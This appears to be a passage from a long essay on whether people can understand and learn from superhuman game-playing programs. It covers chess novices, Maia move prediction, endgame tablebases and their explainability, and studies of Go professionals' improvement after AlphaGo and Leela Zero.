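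A rating shows whether a player has improved, but not whether she has understood any particular idea. de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt (2007), in *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding*, came closer to testing that. They had one group of novices explain chess moves to themselves, a second group predict the moves, and a third just watch. In the test afterwards, the novices who had explained the moves checkmated the black king more often than the others. Those who had only predicted did no better than those who had watched. So novices can learn principles from moves they didn't choose, but predicting the moves may not be enough.

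### Which moves come naturally at each rating

A coach has to guess which moves a student would find without help. The Maia models estimate this from millions of games. The original Maia was a set of neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one rating range. Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, uses a single network that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. It learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and mixes them for ratings in between. For a player rated k, the list for 0 has a weight of (5000 − k)/5000, which is 0.68 at 1600 and 0.5 at 2500. Anyone can keep the position fixed, change the rating, and see how the predicted moves change.

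Maia-3 correctly predicts the player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for a rival model called Allie. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model could memorise, and moves by players who were short of time. Maia-3 is noticeably more accurate when it is given the previous seven positions as well as the current one, which would make sense if people are following plans.

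Maia-3's accuracy at predicting human moves will never reach 100%, because two players with the same rating often choose different sensible moves. The probabilities it assigns to moves are more informative than its single best guess. For example, if it gave a move a 3% chance at a rating of 1600 and a 40% chance at 2200, that would suggest that players typically learn to find the move somewhere between those ratings.

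A 1600-rated player's failure to find a move would not show that the player can't understand it. For example, suppose Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind pawns on g7 and h7, with a white knight on h6. White puts the queen on g8, next to the king. The king can't take it because the knight protects it, so a rook has to. The rook now fills the king's only free square, and the knight moves to f7 with checkmate. Many beginners would never consider giving up the queen, but most of them could follow the idea within a minute of seeing it. Maia's data come from players who had to find their own moves in little time, so they don't measure what those players could understand after an explanation.

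A predictable move can also be mistaken for one the player understands. Beginners castle early because books tell them to, and a model can predict that they will, but many of them couldn't explain what goes wrong if they don't.

The models may still help to show where explanations are likely to work. If a move is rare at 1600 and common at 2000, many people only slightly better than a 1600-rated student know the idea and remember learning it. She has no such teachers for a move that is rare at every human rating, as is probably the case for some of the engine moves that club players find puzzling.

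### Whether players can see skill above their own

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (Yudkowsky, 2025) features a weaker player who, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't know that he is missing something. The story eventually turns to the warning Yudkowsky is best known for, that superhuman AI could kill everyone, but most of its first half is about chess. Mr Humman, a small-town player, believes he has reached the "top tier", where everyone knows the important ideas and differs only in style. When an International Master visits, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of winning. A neighbour points out that this would require a rating of about 2330 against the master's 2400.

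Humman loses to a chess master and thinks the game was close until he lost his last rook. In fact, the master had been ignoring his mistakes to make the game last longer. Humman notices how fast the master moves, which anyone can see, but he can't imagine that the moves themselves were better, because he saw no idea in them that he didn't already know. The argument is that a player judges moves with the same knowledge he uses to find them, so he can't see the quality his own moves lack.

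Real players also overrate themselves, though by much less. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025) surveyed 3,388 tournament players with an average of 18.8 years' experience. On average, they put their true ability 89 points above their rating. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were about right. *Overconfidence in tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2010) also found that players in real chess and poker tournaments overestimated how well they would do against the other entrants.

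By the rating formula, a player rated 1600 can expect to score about 0.01 against an International Master rated 2400. If she thinks her real strength is 1689, she will expect about 0.016. To expect 0.4, as Humman does, she would have to overrate herself by about 730 points, roughly eight times the average error. The survey supports Yudkowsky's claim about which players misjudge themselves most, but Humman exaggerates their error.

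Humman's mistake may not come from poor perception, either. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes competitive bridge players who knew how they ranked against others and remembered their past results without bias, but still predicted that they would do better than they did. Weaker players were more overconfident, as in chess. Some of this looks like optimism, and Humman is also quite vain. When the master clearly tells him that he reacts to the board as it stands and doesn't try to imagine it five or fifteen moves later, he is disappointed not to get a compliment.

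Several readers criticised the story. One faulted its chess, for example because Humman is surprised that the master castled early, which is standard advice for beginners. Another discussion was about Humman's view that players differ only in style. Style can matter between players of similar strength, so that A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Humman wrongly applied this to an opponent far above him, where the difference in strength far outweighs any difference in style.

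None of these surveys tested the more interesting claim that weaker players can't see how good a stronger player's moves are. To test it, researchers would have to show club players unlabeled moves by masters and by other club players, and ask them to judge the quality. Ericsson's remark suggests that many would at least notice something odd about the masters' moves. They would then be noticing more than Humman did, who saw nothing that needed explaining.

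## Endgame tables: perfect play that resists explanation

An endgame table gives the result of each position and usually the number of moves the win takes. It contains better moves than any grandmaster could find, but no ideas behind them, whereas a grandmaster whose move puzzles a club player usually had an idea, even if she has trouble putting it into words. Anyone can look up a perfect move for free, so these tables are a good test of how much people can learn from perfect play when nobody can tell them the reasons for it.

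### Building a table backwards

The mathematician Richard Bellman described the modern method in 1965, according to Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*. An engine searches forward from the position on the board, whereas Bellman's method starts from every possible checkmate and works back. For king and queen against king, the program does the following:

1. It lists every arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Because the board is symmetrical, Black's king needs only ten squares, which leaves at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements.
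2. It marks every position where Black is in checkmate with a distance of 0.
3. It marks a position with White to move if at least one move leads to a marked position. The distance is one more than the smallest distance White can reach.
4. It marks a position with Black to move if Black has legal moves and all of them lead to marked positions. The distance is the largest one Black can reach.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new to mark. White can't force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

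Suppose Black's king is on c8, White's king is on c6, White's queen is on g7, and Black is to move. Black's king can go only to b8 or d8. The queen then mates on b7 or d7, where White's king protects it. Both replies lead to positions with a distance of 1, so this position also gets a 1. With White's king on c5 instead and White to move, the king can step to c6, so that position gets a 2.

Captures and promotions lead to positions with other sets of pieces, so the program needs those tables first. For eight pieces, Lichess' *Op1* puts endings without pawns first, then endings with one pawn, then two, and so on. The ending of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings, because a pawn can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight.

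The moves are correct because each position's distance to checkmate is consistent with the distances of the positions one move away. If a position with White to move has a distance of 20, some move leads to a position marked 19, every Black reply to that leads to 19 or less, and the numbers keep falling until checkmate. A second program can confirm this for the whole table, one position at a time. But the table stores only these numbers, not ideas such as the opposition.

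The best move can depend on what a table counts. Many tables count the moves to "conversion", meaning checkmate or a capture or promotion that leads to a simpler win. In one line that Stiller's program found, White has a rook and knight against two knights, and plays 242 moves before capturing a knight. White could have mated one move sooner by giving check with the rook, but capturing was the fastest conversion.

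### The longest wins

These are the longest known forced wins for each number of pieces, counting both kings and measuring to conversion.

| Pieces | Ending | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Queen against rook | 31 |
| 5 | Two knights against pawn | 115 |
| 6 | Rook and knight against two knights | 243 |
| 7 | Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 |
| 8 | Rook, two bishops and pawn against queen and pawn | 584 |

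The longest known checkmate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, but ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) explains why that number is a little misleading. White starts with a queen and a pawn, promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and only then reaches the difficult ending. Marc Bourzutschky, the physicist who found the 584-move win, prefers to count moves to conversion because that leaves out such preliminary moves.

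People had expected to find a win of more than 1,000 moves with eight pieces, and one may still exist. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal eight-piece positions. The tables that Lichess put online cover the 1.3% in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path, and these positions make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. Lichess does not expect the full set soon.

These tables include some positions from famous games. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could draw at move 66 only by moving the bishop to the corner square h1. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and anyone can now look it up in a moment.

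### Walter Browne's two games

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, built an early table for queen against rook and connected it to his chess machine, Belle. Players had known since the eighteenth century that the queen wins. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes first-hand a challenge to top players at a tournament in New Jersey to win with the queen. They called it easy, then failed "again and again" against the computer's defence.

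Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, made the best-known attempt in 1978. He had the queen in a position where perfect play would have won the rook or given checkmate in 31 moves. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. After 45 moves he saw that he couldn't finish in time and conceded the draw.

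Browne studied the ending and played again later that month from a different starting position. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. DavidMMIX points out in *Browne v Belle* that Browne won the second game by repeating one pattern over the last 16 moves. The pattern is a zugzwang, a position in which a player would be safe if he could pass, but he has to move and every move makes things worse.

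Two games by one grandmaster can't show how well people in general learn this ending. But Browne probably did learn something, because he couldn't have memorised the table and the second position was new to him. He learned to play well enough to win just within the fifty-move limit, though not perfectly.

Others have since worked out much of what he needed. The English grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote three books based on endgame tables, divides the ending into four stages. White first brings the king up and drives Black's king towards the edge. Black then tries to hold with the rook on the fourth rank from the edge, then the third, and finally the second.

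The last stage ends in a position that François-André Danican Philidor published in 1777. White has the king on c6 and the queen on a5, and Black has the king on b8 and the rook on b7. If it is Black's turn, the rook has to leave the king, and White wins it with a series of checks. For example, if the rook goes to b2, a queen check on e5 also attacks the rook. If it is White's turn, White has to reach the same position with Black to move. The queen checks on e5, checks again on a1 and returns to a5, while Black's king steps into the corner and back. This takes White three moves and Black two, so it is now Black's turn.

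A club player can learn that in an evening. The defence on the third rank is much harder, since White has to move the queen away from what looks like an ideal square. Nunn thinks that even strong players need to know this method beforehand, but that knowing how to handle two positions is enough. Some of the recommended lines are slower than the table's because a longer, more systematic win is easier to remember.

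The ending is still difficult in practice. In 2006 the grandmaster Alexander Morozevich reached it with the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko but allowed a stalemate. Hannes Stefánsson won it against Karsten Müller, who co-wrote a standard book on endgames. At two points Stefánsson's choices lengthened the win by four moves and three moves compared with perfect play, but he had moves to spare.

### John Roycroft and the two bishops

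Experts were wrong about the result of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up that seemed to hold the draw. John Roycroft, a British authority on endgame studies, questioned their analysis in 1972, and in 1983 Thompson used a computer to show that the bishops generally win, though this can take 66 moves to conversion.

Roycroft then tried to master the ending using Thompson's table, an attempt described in Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko's *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame* (1987). He could look up the best move in any position of the ending, and he knew more about endgames than almost anyone, but he still did not learn to win it reliably.

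This is good evidence that access to perfect moves isn't enough to teach someone an ending. It is weaker evidence that nobody could teach it, because Roycroft had no teacher. The table gave him the moves, but he had to invent the ideas himself, which put him in a worse position than Philidor's readers.

People have sometimes judged long endings correctly without a computer. Stiller reports that Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian chess writer, studied rook and bishop against two knights in the early 1900s and decided that the defence was hopeless. Max Euwe, a mathematician and world champion, later wrote that this seemed to be untrue. When Stiller computed the table, the stronger side won 95% of the positions, and some of the wins took more than 200 moves. Amelung was closer to the truth than Euwe, but he can't have known how to play those wins. Knowing who wins ranks below checking, the lowest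 of the five grades of understanding, because it doesn't include a move.

### The human window

Michie, a British pioneer of AI, used endgames to work out what makes a method usable by people. A computer can store the answer to every position and calculate almost nothing, or store only the rules of chess and calculate everything, but people can do neither. Michie argued that people can understand a method only if it falls within what he called the human window, meaning that it is small enough to remember and quick enough to work out in one's head.

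In queen against rook, pure memory and pure search both fall far outside the window. There are about 10 × 60 × 62 × 61 = 2.3 million arrangements with White to move, roughly 45 times the 50,000 patterns that a master is thought to know. If White instead remembered nothing and searched 31 moves ahead, with 20 choices at each turn against Black's 10, there would be 20³¹ × 10³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁰, lines to search. Many of these lines pass through the same positions, and a program could save a lot of time by storing its results for those positions, but it would then be starting to build the table.

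Nunn's four stages are within, or close to, the limits of what a player can remember and calculate. The player learns a handful of positions and goals instead of 2.3 million answers, and fills the gaps with short calculations. King and pawn against king fits more easily within those limits. It has fewer than 94,000 arrangements with White to move, and a few rules about the opposition and the squares in front of the pawn settle most of them.

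The window depends on the person, so a method that suits a grandmaster may be too demanding for a club player. It can also move as people find better names for concepts. For example, someone who has learned what the opposition is can remember "take the opposition" more easily than a list of squares.

### Machines that have to teach

In 1988 Michie turned this concern with comprehensibility into a standard for machine learning. He called a learner weak if it makes better predictions as it gets more data, and strong if it also expresses what it has learned as explicit rules. An ultra-strong learner must also be able to teach those rules to a person, who then performs better than if she had studied the same data alone. Endgame tables wouldn't meet even the weak definition, since they are computed rather than learned, but the ultra-strong requirement is a fair test of any explanation because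 the student must measurably improve, not just say that she finds the rules clear.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran such a test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used inductive logic programming, in which a computer looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples and background facts. People who saw only the examples couldn't work out the relation behind them, but people who were given the computer's definition could apply it correctly to new cases. So people can use some ideas that they have trouble discovering themselves. The relations were far simpler than a chess ending, though.

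A related experiment in the same paper tested how well people understood logic programs. Their understanding depended on the program's complexity and on whether it used intermediate concepts with meaningless names. When a computer invents a useful concept, it may give it a name like "p1", which helps a reader less than a name like "parent".

Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about it. Players took turns claiming territories, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning. Some participants received explanations based on those rules, while others learned by themselves.

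The researchers proposed two limits on a helpful explanation, which closely resemble Michie's window. The rule mustn't be too complex for a person to take in, and following it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. People who received explanations did significantly better than people who learned alone when the rules met both conditions, and significantly worse when the rules didn't.

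The harmful explanations were based on correct rules. A participant who tries to follow a rule that is too long for her may lose track halfway, after giving up the rougher method she would have found by herself. If something similar happens in chess, a coach who tries to teach everything in the table could leave a student playing worse than before. The game had only nine territories, so people can reach the limits of what they can follow even on small problems.

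Rules can be short enough for a person to follow and still be bad advice. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) turned seven patterns from an older learning system into rules that suggest moves. One rule suggests any move that attacks both the king and another piece, which players call a fork. Others look for checks, pins and similar tactics. Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games and compared each suggested move with the one a chess engine ranked highest.

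The measure adds the errors of up to three suggestions, dividing the error of the i-th suggestion by log₂(1 + i) so that later suggestions count less. Lower scores are better. A rule that suggests three moves, each 100 centipawns worse than the engine's choice, scores 100 + 63 + 50 = 213. By Stockfish 14's evaluations, a baseline that picked moves at random scored 328, and all seven rules did worse, from 339 for one that looks for discovered checks to 748 for one that looks for skewers. By the evaluations of a version of Maia trained to play like a beginner, five of the seven rules beat the random baseline.

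The comparison with random moves is a little harsh, because a rule that suggests several moves accumulates more error than a rule that suggests one move of the same quality. But the fork rule, as Krishnan and Martens word it, has an obvious flaw. It leaves out whether the opponent can simply capture the forking piece, which beginners also overlook. The rules are easy to read, but a player would have to learn the exceptions before the rules were any use to her. Krishnan and Martens proposed adding the rules to Maia to see whether it won more games, but they didn't test the rules on people.

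### Brute facts or an unwritten textbook

In the LessWrong discussion about understanding superhuman AI, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the long wins in endgame tables can't be explained. In a mate in 50, he wrote, each move is best because of the whole tree of possibilities, and any feeling of understanding is largely an illusion. He called such moves "brute facts" and doubted that even an arbitrarily intelligent being could understand them. He compared them to the billionth digit of pi and the digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops.

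Endgame tables can be compressed, like the digits of pi and unlike those of omega. A short program can produce any digit of pi if it has enough time, but no program can produce many more digits of omega than its own length allows. The five steps above would fit on a page and generate the whole table, but they take far too much calculation for a person. There may be no description that is both short and quick to use, though the table's size doesn't prove that. King and pawn against king has such a description, and its table is also much too large to memorise.

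Gwern's argument is strongest when applied to the claim that a move is the fastest. One king move may win in 47 moves and another in 48 because of a detail thirty moves later, and there may be no further explanation. Players rarely need to know this. A club player wants to know how to win at all, and Nunn's method for queen against rook teaches that while leaving out much of what the table contains. The win in this ending can be explained, even though the exact order of moves may be partly a brute fact.

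David Manheim, who started the discussion, replied that endgames are a special case because the answers come from exhaustive search, not greater intelligence. As he understood it, computers outplay people there by memorising positions or looking further ahead, not by having better intuitions. This is true of the tables, since the method would work just as well if the rules of chess were arbitrary. But it doesn't rebut Gwern's claim that the moves are incomprehensible, which Manheim later cited himself. It does affect how far one can generalise from endgames to problems that can't be searched exhaustively.

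Another commenter questioned whether the wins are incomprehensible. Perhaps there is an elegant way of looking at these endings, and current AI is too poor at judging what humans know to write the textbook. Queen against rook offers some support for this, because Browne failed at it in 1978 and books now break it into stages. But Philidor had already supplied the last stage two centuries earlier, and the ending takes at most 31 moves, far fewer than 517.

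One could test the textbook idea by applying Michie's standard to a harder ending, such as two bishops against knight. A person or machine would write a short method for winning it. One group of players would study the method while a second group spent the same time with the table. Both groups would then try to win unfamiliar positions against perfect defence within a fixed number of moves. If the first group did much better, the win wouldn't be a brute fact in any sense that matters to players. If it didn't, Gwern may be right, or the written method may be bad.

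Measuring how much the winning method can be compressed would give better evidence for Gwern's view. A program could search for rules that keep the win and make progress, without requiring the fastest move, and record how the number of mistakes falls as it allows more rules. There is probably something to teach if fifty rules handle nearly every position, but probably not if eliminating the mistakes takes a list almost as large as the table.

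Manheim's explanation suggests a different experiment, in which a neural network plays these endings without looking ahead or using a table. If it wins most of the difficult positions, it has found regularities that don't depend on trying everything. Modern engines already play endgames so well that adding tables barely improves their results. This only hints that such regularities exist, because the engines also search deeply and most endings in their games are much easier than the record wins. Even a network that passed the test might rely on millions of small adjustments, which would put its method outside the human window too.

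## What professional Go and chess players learned from superhuman programs

A neural network first beat one of the world's strongest Go players in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol four games to one. Archives hold the moves of nearly every important professional game, so researchers can compare how people played before and after that match. Chess has no clear dividing line like this, because engines overtook people gradually and players had trained with them for decades.

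### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to enclose more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player can capture them by surrounding them. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which by traditional thinking gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

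DeepMind put the chance of a human choosing AlphaGo's move at about one in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) includes two accounts of how people reacted to it. David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, was in Seoul and recalls that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games. Baker paused, then tried to work out the reason for the move, and the room spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

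Silver said in 2020 that players had come to see the move as reasonable and that it was part of Go knowledge. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis still calls it creative. Lee recalls in Google's *8 years later* how brilliantly AlphaGo played.

Silver also credits move 37 with winning the game, which is harder to prove. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed the game with KataGo, a later superhuman program, and found that the largest jump in AlphaGo's favour came at move 50. Lee made the even-numbered moves, so this was probably his mistake. Move 37 may have helped cause it, but this can't be proved with a forced sequence of moves, as a checkmate can, so players who call move 37 good are partly trusting the program.

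### How to score a human move

To find out whether professionals learned from such moves, researchers have a program mark their games. It evaluates the position after the human's move and the position after its own choice, and the difference is the loss:

loss = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the human's move),

where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's choice would give White a 54% chance and White's actual move gives 51%, the move loses 3 percentage points. A player who picks the program's move loses nothing.

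The loss measures agreement with the program's judgement, which is much better than any human's, so a falling loss is good evidence of better play. But the loss from a mistake depends on the position. When White already has a 99% chance of winning, a careless move adds very little to the loss, while a similar move in a balanced position might add 10 percentage points.

### Moves alone, and moves with analysis

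*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) scored 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. The average loss in the chance of winning was 3.52 percentage points. Before AlphaGo's victory, these players could learn only from human games. For the next 19 months they could also study AlphaGo's games, but saw only the moves it had played. In October 2017, a free program called Leela Zero came out that displayed several candidate moves for any position, with the chance of winning after each and the continuation it expected.

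The average loss barely changed after AlphaGo's victory, but it fell markedly after Leela Zero's release. Players improved only in their first 50 moves each, or about the first 100 stones on the board. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the average loss was about the same after Leela Zero as before AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues suggest that these later positions may be too complicated and vary too much between games for players to learn much from them. The uneven scale could also hide some progress. If both players open better, they reach the middle of the game with more equal chances, and the same mistake then takes more percentage points off a player's chance of winning.

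Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI once they could see its "reasoning processes" as well as its actions. The phrase is generous, because Leela Zero's output, like a chess engine's, didn't include reasons. But a professional could enter the move she would have played and see what was wrong with it, whereas with AlphaGo's games she could only guess. John Roycroft could look up any position in his endgame table and still failed to master two bishops against a knight. He needed a complete winning method, while the professionals could benefit from playing each opening move slightly better.

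Leela Zero also gave players much more material, since they could analyse any number of positions with it on their own computers, while only a few of AlphaGo's games were published. Some of the later improvement may be a delayed response to AlphaGo, if its ideas took more than a year to absorb. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the analysis.

South Korea's mandatory military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months for men, provided a second comparison. Players in the army had neither the time nor the computers to study with Leela Zero, and their average loss stayed roughly flat while other players' losses fell. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from a general change in the professional game. But soldiers could play at most one tournament a month, so they also missed ordinary practice and contact with other professionals. There were probably few of them,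 too, so a modest improvement would have been easy to miss.

### Who improved, and by how much

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, covered more countries, with 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019. Their main results concern the first 30 moves of each game, 15 by each player. Before strong programs became available, each move reduced the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points. That loss then fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Over 15 moves, the total fell from about 37 points to about 26. Opponents were making mistakes too, so a player's chance of winning didn't drop by 37 points in the opening.

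Professionals' play was improving by 0.007 points a quarter before the release, and it improved by a further 0.116 points a quarter afterward. Professionals can't consult a program during a game, so the gain after the release must come from what they had learned before the game.

Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, eight months earlier than the Korean study does, because an update that month made Leela, the forerunner of Leela Zero, stronger than any human. Some of the players who supposedly had only AlphaGo's moves to study could therefore have been using Leela, so the slight improvement in that period may not be due to AlphaGo's moves at all.

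Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Their win rate against older players also rose, from 53.1% before the release to 58.5% after it. Some of that rise may be due to ageing, since the young players gained experience while some of their opponents passed their peak. After controlling for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate that young players' chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers had no data on who used a program, so they used age and nationality as rough indicators of use. Japanese professionals, who had less exposure to the programs, improved less than Chinese and Korean ones.

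Younger players' advantage was concentrated in the opening, as the Korean results would suggest. It averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180, for totals of 6.1 and 9.0 points. The remaining 150 moves therefore account for about 2.9 points, or 0.02 a move, which is about a tenth of the opening average.

Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones. The loss fell by up to 49.3% among the lowest fifth and up to 44.8% among the top tenth. This trend may not hold for club players, since even weak professionals are far stronger than they are.

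Older evidence from chess is more relevant to amateurs. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied the effect of chess computers, using the fact that they reached players in Western Europe from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989. As Choi and colleagues summarise the study, the computers helped players who were weaker than the machines. Similarly, professional Go didn't improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far below professional strength. It seems that a program helps only players weaker than itself, and early chess computers were stronger than many amateurs. But these computers offered a single move with no analysis, and Gaessler and Piezunka think they helped mainly by replacing scarce human training partners. A club player could have improved this way without understanding why the computer chose its moves.

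### Did they only memorise openings?

Professionals may simply have memorised the programs' openings, since the improvement is largest where memorising is easiest. Choi and colleagues found some evidence for this. Compared with older players, young players became 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Leela Zero's top move, but only 1.8 points more likely to choose one of its top five. Part of the change was therefore a switch from good moves to the program's top move, which could reflect copying or better judgement. Lee Sedol sees a good deal of copying in modern Go and compares it to taking moves from an answer key, in a passage from MIT Technology Review quoted in the forum post *Article* (towforce, 2026).

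*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the memorising explanation on 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using KataGo to score the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply.

They also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in their database. They calculated a novelty score by subtracting that move's number from 60, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50. Scores tend to fall gradually as the database grows, but they jumped after 2016–17. According to Cerioli and colleagues, Bret Beheim's 2025 study of openings likewise found that openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilized.

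The new moves got better as well. Before the programs, the move that departed from previously recorded games lost 0.61 percentage points more than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, which cut the difference to 0.09. This improvement doesn't rule out memorising, because a player can prepare a new move at home with a program and learn the follow-up.

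Shin and colleagues ran more direct tests. They removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games no longer match any earlier recorded game by move 21. Players' replies improved even when the opponent's last move differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers also added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the database, treating them as if they had been played before AlphaGo. If players had been copying whole sequences from programs, many of their new moves should no longer have counted as new, but the results hardly changed.

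These tests make it very unlikely that professionals only memorised whole-board openings, but they are weaker evidence against players having memorised parts of the board. Go openings rely on joseki, which are standard sequences for a corner. A player who knows 20 sequences for each corner can combine them in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways, so a whole-board position may never have occurred before even if every corner is familiar. Excluding moves that match KataGo's doesn't solve this, because a player may have memorised a move that a different program ranked first. The 600,000 moves also make up only 10,000 openings of 60 moves, far fewer than professionals could have seen while studying.

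In a 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, combined memory with judgement. He played with a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points of territory. Lantz discusses the match with Nate Morse, a Go teacher, in *Go Lives*. After losing the first game, Shin won the second using a notoriously complicated joseki, which he played perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. It was also a clever choice for protecting his lead, since it filled a large part of the board and left less room for things to go wrong. He won the third game by 11.5 points, although KataGo was running without some settings that help it in handicap games.

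Morse says that AI taught people to break off any pattern when the rest of the board requires it, though they had expected it to give them new patterns to copy. Someone who had only memorised the patterns wouldn't know when to do that. Morse thinks Shin could calculate at least as well as KataGo in this match, but lacked its ability to judge which of two good-looking positions was better.

Professionals may also have developed an intuition for good moves, which is different from memorising sequences or being able to explain the moves. In the MIT Technology Review passage, a top player named Kim says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing a gut feeling. According to the article, even top players don't understand all of the AI's moves. This gut feeling resembles the pattern recognition that Chase and Simon proposed for chess masters. A professional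 who has seen a program's evaluations of thousands of positions may choose well in a new one without being able to say why. On the five grades of understanding, that would be transfer without explanation. The before-and-after studies can't measure whether players can explain their moves, because game records contain only the moves.

### More tangled positions

In an October 2026 study, Cerioli and colleagues looked at a different sign of AI's influence. They measured tension, their term for how much different parts of the board depend on each other. They treated each group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network, then added stones at random and had KataGo estimate how this changed who would own each area. Two points had a strong link if they were close together and their ownership tended to change together.

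The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, so it depends more on how interconnected the fights are than on how many there are. Two areas with a link of strength 2 have a tension of 2. Adding a separate pair with the same link strength leaves the tension at 2, but three areas that all have links of strength 2 to each other have a tension of 4.

In professional Go games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high. It is now only slightly below the level in Leela Zero's games. Simple habits, such as how far players place each stone from the previous one, don't explain the rise.

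The change began in 2008, so AlphaGo can't have started it. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but these played at amateur level, and Choi and colleagues found no sign that professionals' moves improved after the 2015 release. It seems more likely that the professional style was already changing for other reasons and that AlphaGo accelerated the change.

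The study's error rates don't establish the claim in its title that AI taught people to handle complexity. In games that were still close, professionals since 2016 made errors, defined as moves that lose more than three points of territory, on 4.4% of moves. They made almost none in the first 40 moves, but the rate approached 15% around move 180. Programs in computer tournaments averaged 2.1%. There are no matching figures for professionals before 2016. The Korean study offers a hint of improvement, since players' losses after their 50th move stayed about the same, which would have taken more skill if positions had become more complex by then.

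The study also includes amateurs, from 18 kyu (close to a beginner) to 9 dan (the strongest amateur rank). Their games all date from 2018 and 2019, so we can't tell from them whether amateurs learned anything from AI. Tension falls steadily as rank rises. Beginners fight at close quarters and leave many stones open to capture, which makes their boards even more tangled than boards with random moves. Tension drops below the random level at around 10 kyu, and the strongest amateurs come close to the professionals. A weak player who tried to imitate modern professionals by making the game more complicated might play more like a beginner.

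### Chess players and AlphaZero

Chess professionals already had superhuman engines when AlphaZero appeared in 2017. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, studied more than 2,000 of its games for their 2019 book *Game Changer*. They described its play in terms that chess players already used, such as piece activity and attacks on the king. One theme was the advance of a rook's pawn (a pawn on the edge of the board) towards the opposing king.

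Suppose Black's king is on g8, with pawns on f7, g6 and h7, and White pushes a pawn to h6. This pawn guards g7, the king's only escape from a back-rank mate. It can restrict the king for the rest of the game, so its value may not show until thirty moves later, well beyond the main line an engine displays.

Other grandmasters took up the idea of pushing the rook's pawns, and Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his play. Chess players had less to learn from this idea than Go players did from move 37. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was already known for it in the 1960s, so AlphaZero mostly showed that people had undervalued a plan they could already describe.

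This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Go, because it consists mainly of players' own accounts and a change in fashion. Counting pawn moves wouldn't show whether players had learned when to push the pawn, because players who had only picked up a habit would push it more often whether or not the push was good. One would have to compare positions where an engine rates the push as good with positions where it doesn't. Sadler and Regan's explanations are clear, but they wrote them after seeing how the games went, and a good explanation of one game can fail in the next. DeepMind later tested more directly whether grandmasters could use AlphaZero's ideas in new positions.

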